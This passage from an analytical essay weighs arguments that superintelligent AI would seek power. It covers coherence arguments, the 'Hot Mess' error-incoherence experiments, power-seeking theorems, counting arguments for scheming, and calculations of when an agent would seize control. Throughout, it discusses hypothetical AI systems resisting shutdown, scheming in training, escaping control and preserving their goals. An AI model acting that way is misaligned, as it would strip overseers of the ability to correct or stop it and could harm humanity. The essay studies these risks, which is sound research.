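Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, doubts that economic pressure will push AI systems all the way to utility maximisation. If maximisers tend to cause disasters when their goals are slightly wrong, they will also cause smaller problems for their owners, who will then prefer less single-minded systems. Employers often prefer staff who predictably follow the rules to staff who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways. Grace concludes that the market will probably favour systems that do most of what users want without harmful side effects. She adds that this may still be more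 agency than is good for society, because some of the harm affects people other than the users.

She also questions whether an inconsistent system would repair itself. A system might prefer apples to bananas, value bananas and oranges equally, prefer oranges to pears, and prefer pears to apples. If it notices that it has treated oranges inconsistently and decides to value them the same as pears, its preferences still form a cycle. Grace suspects that most repairs would work better than this one, but showing that incoherence is wasteful doesn't establish how fast a given system would improve, or what goals it would have afterwards.

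### Which predictions need which kind of goal

Grace distinguishes utility maximisers from *pseudo-agents*, which push towards certain outcomes without taking every opportunity to bring them about. Like Heylighen, she thinks no physical system can maximise perfectly, so every real agent is a pseudo-agent to some degree. She illustrates the range with a thermostat. A better one might also control the windows, while a system at the far end would keep the room at 68 degrees by upgrading the house, buying research and building a mining empire.

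Weak pseudo-agents act less like maximisers than humans do. Grace imagines a household robot made of a huge number of rules such as "if in the hallway, move north". It might tidy the house reliably, but it wouldn't look for strange new ways to do so, and nothing in it would push it to become more coherent.

Forecasts about superintelligence differ in how much of this consistency they require.

| Prediction | What the system must be like |
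|---|---|
| It gets round familiar obstacles in its job | Good trained reflexes are enough |
| It blocks a shutdown in the middle of a job | It has a habit of doing so, or it wants to finish the job and understands the off switch |
| It spends months on a new plan to gain control over people | It has an aim that lasts across situations, and it searches for new means |
| It takes every resource it can reach, however small the benefit | It is close to a utility maximiser, and more resources always raise its utility |

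Thornley's and Shah's objections weaken the last prediction most, because it relies most heavily on the mathematics. The third prediction is frightening enough, and it requires no more consistency than an ambitious politician has. Grace herself says that humans seem enough like utility maximisers to be alarming. So someone can reject the coherence theorems completely and still expect a superintelligence to seize power. But that person needs evidence that the system will be at least as persistent as a human, and a weak pseudo-agent could do a great deal of useful work without that much persistence.

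### The "hot mess" experiments

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure how consistent AI systems are when they fail. They ask whether a failing system pursues the wrong goal or is just a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal. They run a model many times on the same task and split its error into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance.

*Bias* is systematic error, the distance between the model's average result and the right one. *Variance* is how much the results scatter around that average. They measure *error-incoherence* as variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if all of its error comes from variance.

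A run's score on a programming task depends on which automatic tests the program passes. Suppose a model passes a particular test in a share *q* of its runs. The error on that test is then 1 − *q*, the squared bias is (1 − *q*)², and the variance is *q*(1 − *q*). Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the error, which equals *q*. So a model that passes the test half the time has an error-incoherence of 50% on that test, and one that passes 90% of the time has an error-incoherence of 90%, even though it is far more reliable.

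The team tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of models, running each question at least 30 times. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, 500 programming problems from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, and questions about the models' attitudes to matters such as being disconnected. On one question about disconnection, Sonnet 4 switched between the two answers on almost every run. The team chose this example because its variance was among the highest, but it still shows the risk of inferring a stable wish to survive from a single answer.

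The clearest result is that, on every task, errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, so the team also compared longer and shorter runs of the same question, splitting them at the median length. The longer runs were much more incoherent but about as accurate. Telling a model to use more reasoning slightly reduced its incoherence, except for Sonnet 4.

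The results on model size are mixed. Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters, made fewer errors on general-knowledge questions. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions and tended to be less consistent on the hardest, though the latter trend is noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks, with about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance. The researchers infer that the networks learned the right target sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

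Averaging several attempts reduces variance, and with o4-mini the variance was inversely proportional to the number of attempts averaged. For example, if squared bias is 0.04 and variance is 0.16, error-incoherence is 80%. Averaging 16 attempts would cut the variance to 0.01 and error-incoherence to 20%. The team points out that an AI acting in the world often can't average over attempts, because it can't undo its first one.

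Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They make an exception for goals that developers train into a system by mistake, which they argue deserve relatively more attention.

### How far the experiments bear on superintelligence

In *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, the forum writer RobertM objects that a model can have a very high error-incoherence while making almost no errors, so a high score would be weak evidence of whether the model could pursue a goal against human interests. He also reads most of the experiments on model size as showing that coherence stayed the same or increased as models got larger. He notes that AI companies are working hard to build systems that solve very difficult problems over long periods.

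In the comments on the same post, a member of the research team agreed that "coherence" was too broad a word and that some of the writing overstated the implications for superintelligence. The team had studied whether errors agree across separate runs, not whether the errors within one run fit together. Sohl-Dickstein, another member of the team, defended the main conclusion, replying that companies try to reduce total error and do not choose how the remaining error divides into bias and variance. He also expects measured trends to predict the behaviour of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do. In a revised summary, Hägele and colleagues call the trend with length their most robust finding and describe the relationship with intelligence as inconsistent.

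Even the trend with length may have another explanation. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that on many questions, a long chain of reasoning can make more answers look plausible than a short one can. The scatter would then come from the questions rather than the models.

The difference between separate runs and a single run matters most for forecasts of takeover. Suppose an AI does its job in nine runs out of ten, and in the tenth spends weeks carrying out a careful plan to escape human control. If we score each run as a pass or a fail, 90% of its error is variance. By this measure, the system would be mostly a hot mess, but the tenth run would still be dangerous. Sohl-Dickstein is right that it's better if different copies don't share the same bad goal, since they are then less likely to work together, but one persistent copy could still do serious harm.

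A less coherent system can also be more effective than a more coherent one. According to *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Sohl-Dickstein himself has suggested that the capability an agent brings to a goal is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. On an invented scale, an agent with a capability of 100 that applies 90% coherently brings 90 to its goal, while one with a capability of 1,000 that applies only 30% coherently brings 300. Someone replying to *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* made a similar point, saying they were already planning for AIs that are about as much of a mess as humans.

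The study is therefore some evidence against assuming that more capable models automatically fail in more consistent ways, but it is weak evidence about whether a superintelligence would have lasting goals. The models date from summer 2025 or earlier, and measuring bias required tasks with clear right answers. The method largely leaves out hidden aims and open-ended projects, which matter most for this question.

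### What would settle the disagreement

Grace describes what we would see if capable systems didn't need coherent goals. An AI might plan strategically and forecast Walmart's business to make the company profitable, yet have no interest in controlling the world for Walmart's sake. Companies could easily build systems that aren't agents, and we wouldn't see incoherent AIs making themselves more coherent.

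Researchers could test this more directly once systems can reliably complete projects lasting months. They could give one system many unfamiliar projects, run each several times, and record where it departs from its instructions. If the system has a coherent goal of its own, its departures in different projects should serve the same end, and it should sometimes accept a worse result in one project to advance that end in another. If this pattern grew stronger in more capable systems, it would support the assumption behind the goal-agnostic forecasts. If the departures still had nothing in common as projects got longer, that would be evidence against the assumption, although a system hiding its aims could produce the same result.

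## Whether facts about most possible goals tell us about trained systems

Suppose a superintelligence has a stable goal of its own, but nobody knows what it is. A forecaster might still reason that most possible goals give an agent a reason to avoid shutdown, so this system's goal probably does too. This is a *counting argument*, which infers the probability that a trained system's goal has some property from the share of possible goals that have it. Researchers have used such arguments to predict that AI systems will resist shutdown and deceive their trainers.

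### The theorem about power

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) models an agent that moves between a finite number of *states*, such as positions in a maze. At each step the agent picks an action, which takes it to a new state, perhaps with some randomness. A reward function *R* gives every state a number, and in this model the reward is the agent's goal. The *discount rate* γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much a delay reduces a reward's value. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 is worth 9 one step later and 8.1 two steps later. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and it is *optimal* if no other policy earns more discounted reward. The paper uses optimal policies to represent highly intelligent agents.

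They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. If *V\*(s)* is the total discounted reward that an optimal policy earns starting from state *s*, the power of that state is

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) · E[*V\*(s)* − *R(s)*],

where E is the average over some probability distribution of reward functions. Subtracting *R(s)* leaves out the reward for the state the agent is already in, which it can no longer affect. The factor in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A shutdown state that the agent can never leave then has a power of 1/2, the average of one random draw. If the agent can move to either of two states and stay there, its power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. With three such states to choose from it is 3/4.

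An agent that wants to save whales and has many ways to do it is powerful in this sense, even if it has no control over people. Turner and colleagues say they don't yet formally understand when power-seeking agents would disempower others.

There are infinitely many reward functions, so "most reward functions" needs a definition. Turner and colleagues take any reward function and consider every way of rearranging its values among the states, calling each rearrangement a *permutation*. They say most reward functions favour one action over another if, for every starting reward function, at least as many permutations favour the first action as favour the second.

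Now suppose the agent comes to a fork and can't reach either side by any other route. Suppose also that the right side contains a copy of the left, so that every option on the left has a match on the right. Turner and colleagues prove that going right is then optimal for most reward functions. Whenever a reward function makes left better, we can swap the rewards of the left-hand states with those of their copies, and right becomes better. So each reward function that favours left has a partner that favours right, and others may favour right because of options that exist only there.

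A related result covers agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. For most reward functions, such an agent will not end up in any given state that it could stay in forever. Shutdown is usually such a state, because an agent that enters it can't leave. In one Pac-Man position, for example, a ghost will kill Pac-Man if he goes left, while other directions leave thousands of possible futures open. Most reward functions favour avoiding the ghost, even though most of them are nothing like the game's real score.

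### A case with four end states

Suppose an agent can end up permanently in one of four states: shut down, running a factory, proving theorems or guarding a forest. It cares only about its long-run average reward, and the four states have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order. Shutdown has the highest reward in 6 of the 24 possible assignments, so the agent prefers another state in the other 18. If all 24 assignments are equally likely, there is a 75% chance that the agent avoids shutdown.

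But suppose developers train the agent to accept shutdown, and nine times out of ten, training produces one of the six assignments in which shutdown is best. The agent then has only a 10% chance of avoiding shutdown. The theorem still holds, because another state is still best in 18 of the 24 assignments, but we should now predict that the agent will probably accept shutdown.

We can also calculate how strongly training must favour shutdown to reverse the forecast. If each of the six assignments is *k* times as likely as each of the other 18, then

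P(shutdown is best) = 6*k* / (6*k* + 18) = *k* / (*k* + 3).

This is 25% when *k* is 1, 50% when *k* is 3 and 90% when *k* is 27. A forecaster who relies on the count is assuming that *k* is small, which the theorem doesn't establish.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some permutations may be more likely in practice than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, though it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. They also say their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. But elsewhere in the paper they write that agents of the kind they studied "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible". To support that forecast, they would need a claim about which reward functions the agents will have.

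Even when every reward function is equally likely, the action that leads to more power can be less likely to be optimal. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, yet the first is optimal only a third of the time. Tarsney points out that in many situations no suitable notion of power ranks the agent's options, so we can't predict its choice from the fact that power is useful. He expects such results to be more useful for prediction when an agent has a chance of absolute or near-absolute power. A superintelligence might well have that chance, which is a reason to take the theorem seriously despite its simple setting.

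### Dreamland and the old lady

Thorstad examined theorems of this kind in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), and in his 2026 paper he made two objections that bear directly on the count. In one, he imagines replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave. Each state consists of something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so most reward functions favour going there.

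In the example with four end states, suppose we replaced shutdown with nine slightly different ways of counting sheep. There would then be twelve end states, and the best one would involve counting sheep in 75% of the assignments. We would go from predicting that the agent probably avoids shutdown to predicting that it probably ends up counting sheep, even though its training hadn't changed.

Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the theorem with two unattractive answers. If they accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, there is an easy way to make AI safe. If they say that a sophisticated agent would value the sheep-counting states similarly because they are nearly the same, they give up the method of counting states, which was the reason for expecting the agent to avoid shutdown.

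A defender could reply that a running AI can bring about really different outcomes, such as a factory and a forest, while the nine ways of counting sheep differ only in name. This seems right, but which differences are real depends on what the agent cares about. If it cares only about whether humans can correct it, the factory and the forest may be equivalent, leaving only two outcomes to count. So we can't count the outcomes without assuming something about the agent's motives.

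Thorstad's other objection is that we can't learn how an agent came to have its values by permuting them. He imagines that he could help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and that he values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. There are again 24 ways to rearrange the four values, and helping has the highest value in only 6 of them. But nobody would conclude that he had a 75% chance of becoming a criminal. Adding more crimes to the list would increase the share of permutations in which a crime has the highest value, without making him any more likely to commit one.

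The same is true of an AI if its training reliably produces certain values. Thorstad goes further and expects that a superintelligence with imperfect training data and an imperfect capacity for moral learning would still conclude that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. This separate claim is less secure, because an AI can know what humans consider better without caring about it. His objection shows that the count doesn't support predicting that an AI would resist, but it doesn't establish that an AI would comply.

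### Extending the theorem to trained agents

The original theorem covers only optimal policies, and real systems are rarely optimal. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli replaced optimality with a weaker condition. A decision rule is *retargetable* from option A to option B if changing some setting, such as the utility function, switches its choice from A to B. One of their toy rules takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses A if the number is 1 and B otherwise. Changing the number from 1 to any other switches the choice from A to B, and the rule chooses B for five of the six numbers. A rule that always chooses A is not retargetable.

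Turner and Tadepalli prove that for most settings, retargetable rules lead to the larger set of outcomes, and staying alive usually leaves a larger set than dying. The result covers decision rules that are far from optimal, including some that choose partly at random. It doesn't answer Thorstad, because "most" is again a count of settings, and someone who always sets the number to 1 always gets A. Whether an AI is retargetable also depends on its motivation, since an absolute prohibition on resisting shutdown would work like the rule that always chooses A. The theorem is more useful as a warning to developers that if a system's behaviour depends on a setting and most settings are unsafe, they have to get the setting right.

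In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár address training more directly. They consider an agent that has finished training and must choose whether to shut down in a new situation. Two goals can agree about every reward the agent received in training and still disagree about this choice. They show that we can turn a goal that favours shutdown into one that doesn't by swapping the reward for shutting down with the reward for a state the agent can keep returning to. The swap doesn't change the rewards in training.

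The proof requires a high discount rate, γ. If γ is 0.95, a reward of 1 at every step is worth 20 in total. Suppose a goal gives a single reward of 30 for shutting down and 1 per step for carrying on. The agent prefers to shut down, because 30 is more than 20. Swapping the two rewards makes shutting down worth 1 and carrying on worth 30 × 20 = 600, so the agent now carries on. Now take a goal that already favours carrying on, with 2 for shutting down and 10 per step for carrying on. After the swap, shutting down is worth 10 and carrying on is worth 2 × 20 = 40, so the agent still carries on. The swap turns every goal that favours shutdown into one that avoids it, but many goals that avoid shutdown still avoid it after the swap.

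This improves on the original theorem because it leaves out goals that conflict with the agent's training. But it depends on shutdown giving reward only once, and an agent that valued *having obeyed* might count that as a benefit at every later step. Developers could also include shutdown in the training and reward compliance, and then the swap would change the training rewards. Finally, counting goals treats all those that fit the training as equally likely, though a network may learn some more readily than others.

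Turner now doubts that we can learn much about trained systems from his theorems. He considers it misleading to reason about future AI from optimal policies, and says the original paper made the mistake he later criticised in *Reward is not the optimization target*, treating reward as what a trained agent wants. He still thinks the version with Tadepalli is informative about agents that choose between options by how much of something, such as diamonds, each would produce. That is a reasonable use for it, but the forecaster first has to show that training will produce such an agent.

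### The counting argument for scheming

Here, an AI *schemes* if it behaves well in training to gain power later. In his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith discusses an argument that training might produce a schemer even if nobody intends it. A model that honestly earns high reward needs fairly specific goals, while a schemer can have almost any goal that reaches beyond its current task, because earning high reward now would help it pursue that goal later. So there are more possible schemers than honest models, and other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

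Carlsmith calls this the *strict* counting argument and finds a *hazy* version more convincing. The hazy version is just that a model could end up scheming in many ways, so we should take the possibility seriously unless we have some reason to think training avoids it. He admits this version is "not especially principled".

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never learn anything useful. They discuss a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums. The number of ways to assign a sum to every pair while getting all 992 examples right has more than 430 million digits, and almost all of them give the wrong sum for nearly every other pair. A counting argument therefore implies that the network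 will *overfit*, learning its examples without learning to add, but networks trained on this problem do generalise to new pairs.

Researchers have produced networks that fit the training examples but fail on new ones by deliberately rewarding poor performance on other examples. In one experiment, such networks scored below 53% on a test where guessing would score 50%, though their internal settings were close to those of an ordinarily trained network that scored 98.5%. Ordinary training had produced the better network even though there were many bad ones nearby.

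A counting argument can therefore fail even when the ratio it relies on is enormous. In the four-state case, training had to favour the shutdown assignments by a factor of more than three to reverse the forecast. In the addition case, training overcame odds that take hundreds of millions of digits to write out. Someone who argues that schemers outnumber honest models by a trillion to one still has to show that training doesn't favour honest models by more than that.

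Belrose and Pope also object to counting goals as if the same AI could be given any of them. The strict argument is most natural if an AI has a general ability to achieve goals and stores its goal separately. But they expect training to produce habits and abilities specialised for particular tasks, because keeping everything flexible enough to serve any goal is inefficient. On their view, a goal is a description of how a system behaves, so it makes little sense to draw one at random and then work out the behaviour.

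They illustrate this with a hospital planning system in which a language model proposes many plans for an operation and another program chooses the one least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. As the system considers more plans, they expect it to choose odd ones that the second program scores well by mistake, such as having staff clean the operating room forever and never operate. They don't expect it to blackmail the hospital or hack the computer it runs on. This shows that a search for high scores need not become a general plan to control the world. But this system only chooses among proposed medical plans. A superintelligence that could work out the consequences of its own actions over several years would be closer to what Carlsmith has in mind.

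### Replies to the overfitting objection

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, replied that Belrose and Pope should count the algorithms that could produce a network's answers, or the settings of its *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts. They instead count *functions*, meaning complete lists of answers to every possible question. A simple function such as addition corresponds to many more settings than an arbitrary list of 100 million answers, because most of the weights can vary without affecting the result. On this count, we should expect networks to generalise. But Hubinger concedes that nobody understands the space of weights well enough to make the count for scheming.

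A commenter on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* argued that this kind of count would still favour schemers, because a schemer could have almost any goal and honest helpfulness is only one. On this view, a network needs very little information to specify "some goal or other". Scheming also requires the ability to plan ahead and deceive people, but the commenter answered that a superintelligence would have these abilities anyway, since we already assume it is very capable.

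A schemer also has to keep track of both the truth and its cover story, which takes extra computation every time it acts. This may matter little if training favours algorithms that are short to write down, but much more if it favours algorithms that reach an answer in few steps. Belrose and Pope add that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change gradually as the inputs change, while a schemer must change its behaviour drastically when it notices a small sign that it could escape. Both points are some evidence against scheming, but we don't know how strong that evidence is for a system that already does complicated reasoning.

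The comparison with overfitting also has a limit. Researchers know that networks generalise because they test them on new examples. An overfitted network fails these tests, but a competent schemer would pass them because it behaves well whenever it might be observed. The success of ordinary deep learning therefore rules out the counting argument for overfitting much more clearly than it rules out scheming.

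Belrose and Pope can reply that a system which behaves well in every situation it is likely to meet has the right goals in every sense that matters. They compare this to an old puzzle about whether a frog that snaps at flies is aiming at flies or at small black dots. They see no need for a fact about what the frog really wants, since evolution only had to make it behave successfully. Snapping at black dots works as long as they are usually flies, but if someone fills the pond with black pellets, the frog may starve. A superintelligence could create opportunities for itself that never came up in training, and the forecasts that worry people are about what it would do with them.

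Belrose and Pope conclude from these arguments that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. Their objection to the strict counting argument is convincing, but it doesn't support such a low number. Refuting one argument for scheming doesn't show that scheming is unlikely, and training could favour it for reasons that don't depend on counting goals. Cotra's forecast, for example, relies on raters rewarding deception by mistake.

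### Which measure over goals would be informative

A counting argument needs a *measure*, a rule for how much weight each possibility gets. A forum post from May 2026, *counting arguments in ai safety*, shows why with Bertrand's paradox. Draw a triangle with equal sides and its corners on a circle, then draw a random straight line between two points on the circle. The chance that the line is longer than a side of the triangle depends on what we choose at random. If we choose the line's two endpoints, the chance is 1/3. If we choose a point along a radius and draw the line through it at a right angle to the radius, the chance is 1/2. If we choose the line's midpoint from anywhere inside the circle, the chance is 1/4.

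Training determines which of the possible goals an AI gets, so the measure we want is the probability that a given kind of training produces each goal. The measures people use are substitutes for this probability.

| What we count | What it predicts for the addition network | What a forecast about scheming would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Functions that fit the training examples | It fails on new sums, which is wrong | A reason to trust a measure that fails here |
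| Algorithms, with more weight for shorter ones | It learns to add | Evidence that training favours short algorithms over fast ones |
| Settings of the network's weights | It probably learns to add | An estimate of how many settings lead to scheming |
| Results of many actual training runs | Whatever the runs show | Runs similar enough to the training of a superintelligence |

A commenter on *counting arguments in ai safety* objected that almost any measure over possible goals makes friendly ones rare unless we build a lot of specific information into it. Someone who doesn't know an AI's goals still shouldn't give even odds to every claim about them. Nobody would say there is a 50% chance that a superintelligence will spend its time making cat-girls, because such a specific goal would need a specific cause. This is a good reason not to treat friendliness as the default when we know nothing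 about an AI's training.

But training supplies a lot of specific information. The post's author replied with an example from biology. Of all the DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, perhaps only a tiny fraction produce one with legs. We'd be wrong to conclude that intelligent animals rarely have legs, because natural selection strongly favours legs in many environments. The author thinks we don't know how hard it is to create a selection process that favours AIs that don't kill us, and counting possible goals doesn't seem to settle that.

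The defender of counting put the chance that a superintelligence with random weights would be friendly at one in 10⁹⁹⁹⁹. His estimate rose to about 20% with pre-training on human writing, and to about 50% with post-training as well. He said these were just the first numbers that came to mind, and he agreed that almost all the work is in figuring out how the details of training change the starting number. If so, the starting number hardly affects the forecast.

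### What would settle it

We can test a proposed measure on properties that are easy to check. For example, putting the coin in random places in a few percent of training episodes was enough to make the coin-collecting agent go for the coin instead of the usual spot. Far more strange rules than sensible ones fit those episodes, so an unweighted count of rules would not have predicted this.

Researchers could train 1,000 such agents from different random starting weights, vary how often the coin moves, and record how many agents learn each rule. Anyone who proposes a measure would have to predict in advance what share of the agents would learn each rule. If a measure predicted these shares well across many tasks, including tasks for language models already trained on human writing, counting arguments would have a basis they now lack. If no measure predicted better than looking only at what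 training rewards, there would be little reason to count goals.

Scheming is harder to test because a schemer's behaviour in training looks like an honest model's. Researchers would need to identify schemers by examining their internals, or start with small models that are poor at hiding their aims. If the share of schemers in those models matched the prediction, and kept matching it as models became more capable, that would be real evidence for the counting argument. Until then, a forecaster who says that most possible goals lead to scheming still needs evidence about which goals training tends to produce.

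## Whether power being useful means it will be sought, and how much

Even if we knew that power would help almost any superintelligence reach its goals, we wouldn't know whether it would take power, or how much it would give up to get it. Thorstad thinks the usual arguments for catastrophe don't address these questions, and that we can't answer them without saying more about the system's motives.

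### From useful to catastrophic

There is already a gap in Bostrom's convergence thesis, because he infers what agents will pursue from what would help them. Thorstad separates three claims, each of which assumes more about motives than the one before, and a forecast of catastrophe needs all three.

| Claim about AI | Similar claim about people | What the claim assumes about motives |
|---|---|---|
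| Power would help agents achieve many goals | Money would help most people with their plans | The agents have goals |
| Many agents would be likely to pursue power | Most people work for money | Pursuing power would not cost them something they value more |
| They would pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity | Most people would rob banks, or try to rule the world | They would accept the destruction of nearly everything humans care about |

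Thorstad has plenty of uses for money, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He might occasionally compromise on these values, but he wouldn't abandon them for a large sum. An agent usually has several goals, so knowing what would help with one of them isn't enough to predict what it will do. He adds that most people don't want to rule the world, whether or not they could.

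Gallow makes a similar point about becoming a billionaire in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). The money would help him, but he won't try to get it because that would take too much time and he might fail. Some people have replied that a superintelligence could get resources and technology with much smaller drawbacks than a human would face. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says the drawbacks would be small is already assuming something about the agent's desires. He is right about drawbacks such as harm to others. But fear of failure is one thing that holds people back, and a more capable system is more likely to succeed, whatever it wants.

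Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AIs with nation-states. A state that seeks power doesn't necessarily wipe out its competitors, since it may care at least a little about the people who live in them. The comparison shows that an agent can want power without wanting unlimited power. It is less reassuring about a superintelligence, because states also hold back out of fear of losing a war, and a superintelligence may not have that fear.

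Showing that an AI would resist shutdown doesn't establish the claim about catastrophe either. Turner and colleagues conjectured that their agents would gather resources at everyone else's expense, but Thorstad finds little argument for this in their paper. An AI that wants to keep running has a reason to disempower humanity only if it thinks doing so is the best way to keep running. An AI that wants to keep its options open might even prefer to leave humans in place, because without them it would have fewer agents to interact with.

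### How much weight human welfare needs

A small calculation shows what the argument for catastrophe has to assume. Suppose an agent gives weight *w* to its task and 1 − *w* to human welfare. Seizing control would gain it 10 units on the task and cost 100 units of welfare. Compared with leaving humans in control, seizing control is worth

10*w* − 100(1 − *w*).

This is positive only if *w* is greater than 100/110, or about 0.91. An agent with a *w* of 0.8 would leave humans in control, even though it cares four times as much about its task as about people and control would help with the task.

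People who expect a catastrophe can reply that a superintelligence would gain far more than 10 units. If the gain is *G*, the agent seizes control when *w* is greater than 100/(100 + *G*).

| Gain on the task | The agent seizes control if *w* is above |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 |

Suppose the developers intended *w* to be 0.05, but training produced an agent with 0.10. If the gain is 10 or 100, the mistake makes no difference. If the gain is 1,000, the intended agent would leave humans in control, but the actual one would not, even though it gives human welfare nine times as much weight as its task. So a small error in the weights can lead to catastrophe if the gain is large enough.

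Thorstad describes two kinds of serious misalignment, which correspond to the two numbers in this example. In *catastrophic underweighting*, the agent assigns much too little disvalue to human disempowerment. In *rapid swamping*, it values some other goal so highly that an achievable amount of progress toward that goal outweighs the harm to humans. He accepts that developers will probably build agents that are misaligned to some degree, since even valuing green tea slightly too much would count. But he thinks somebody still has to show that the misalignment would be this serious.

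The possible gain depends on the task. An agent that wants as many digits of pi as possible can use every computer it seizes, but one that wants to cure a single disease may have much less to gain. If a complete cure is worth 100 units and the agent expects to get 95 by working with people, control can add at most 5, so *w* would have to be above 0.95. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* argues that some unintended motives may also leave an AI with little to gain from control. For example, if an AI wants a high score from a grader, its developers could give it one as long as they don't catch it doing anything dangerous. This wouldn't work for an AI with more ambitious aims.

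In *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Carlsmith agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that even minor flaws could matter in a system that optimises extremely hard for long-term outcomes. He is less worried than they are because he doesn't think developers need to build such systems, especially at the intermediate levels of capability where AI could help with safety research. That developers could avoid building them is a reason for hope, but predicting what they will build also requires knowing which systems companies will want and what their training will produce.

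The calculation also assumes that the agent expects its takeover to be bad for people. An agent that cared only about human welfare might seize control because it thought it could run the world better. So an agent can value human welfare without valuing humans staying in charge.

Thorstad doubts that training would produce faults large enough for a catastrophe. In an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a superintelligence told to cure cancer gives every living person tumours so that it can test treatments. Thorstad thinks that a system that understood language and morality well would be much less likely to make this mistake. When he put the idea to OpenAI's GPT-4o, he got a refusal stating that the model's goal would be to save lives and end suffering. He also discusses a simple agent that learned to open chests with keys but, when keys were plentiful, collected them and ignored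 the chests. He expects such errors to become less common as systems become more capable and train in a wider range of environments.

GPT-4o's answer is evidence that it understood what people want, but as Loosemore's critics pointed out, a system can understand this without giving it much weight. An agent with a *w* of 0.10 could give the same answer.

### Gallow's agent with random desires

We don't know what weights a superintelligence would have, so we might ask what it would do if its desires were random. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent that could want anything and always chooses what best serves its desires. He gives each possible world a random score for how well it satisfies those desires, under three conditions. Every world has the same average score, scores above the average are as likely as scores equally far below it, and each world's score is independent of the others.

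He then asks a modest question. If the agent has *n* options, is it more likely than 1/*n* to choose a particular one?

If an agent has only two options and no later choices to consider, power being useful doesn't mean the agent will seek it. The agent is as likely to prefer calculating pi to seizing control as the other way round. For any set of desires that favours one option, we can flip every score around the average and get an equally likely set that favours the other. This holds even if seizing control would eventually produce more digits, because Gallow allows the agent to care about how it gets its results, and it might prefer not to interrupt its calculations.

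With three or more options, Gallow finds a bias towards options that *leave less to chance*. For this result he also assumes that the scores come from the same bell curve. The expected value of an option is an average over the worlds it might lead to. If *pᵢ* is the probability of world *i*, the spread of possible values for that option is proportional to

√(Σ *pᵢ²*).

This is 1 for an option with a certain outcome, about 0.71 for an even gamble between two worlds and 0.5 for an even gamble among four. An average of four random scores is rarely very high or very low, so the gamble among four worlds is less likely to be either the best or the worst option. In one of Gallow's illustrations, the agent chooses the three options with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%. He proves that each of three options always has at least a 25% chance of being chosen, so none can have more than 50%.

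The next bias is towards *keeping the same desires*. Suppose the agent can keep its desires and then choose between A and B, or change them in a way that will make it choose A. It might care whether its desires change, so there are three possible results: A with the old desires, B with the old desires, and A with the new ones. If their scores come from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, so the agent keeps its desires two times out of three. This supports part of Bostrom's thesis, although Gallow doesn't claim that it holds in every decision.

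The bias towards keeping desires is disputed. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author, argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Gallow's result concerns an agent that uses its present desires to judge what it would do after they changed, so a forecaster relying on it would have to show that a real system does the same.

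Gallow's last bias is towards *having more choices later*. For example, an agent might see a different one of five prizes each day and have to stop once it takes one. If it knows what all five are, it takes the first only if that is its favourite, so it waits four times out of five. The same reasoning favoured staying on in the earlier toy case with ten outcomes.

But the option that leaves an agent more choices can also be the more dangerous one. Suppose the agent can choose safety, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it chooses again, for up to ten rounds in total. It has eleven plans, because it can play anywhere from zero to ten rounds, and ten of them begin with Russian roulette. If it is equally likely to choose any plan, it will probably play at least once. If it plays all ten rounds, it has only a 16% chance of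 surviving.

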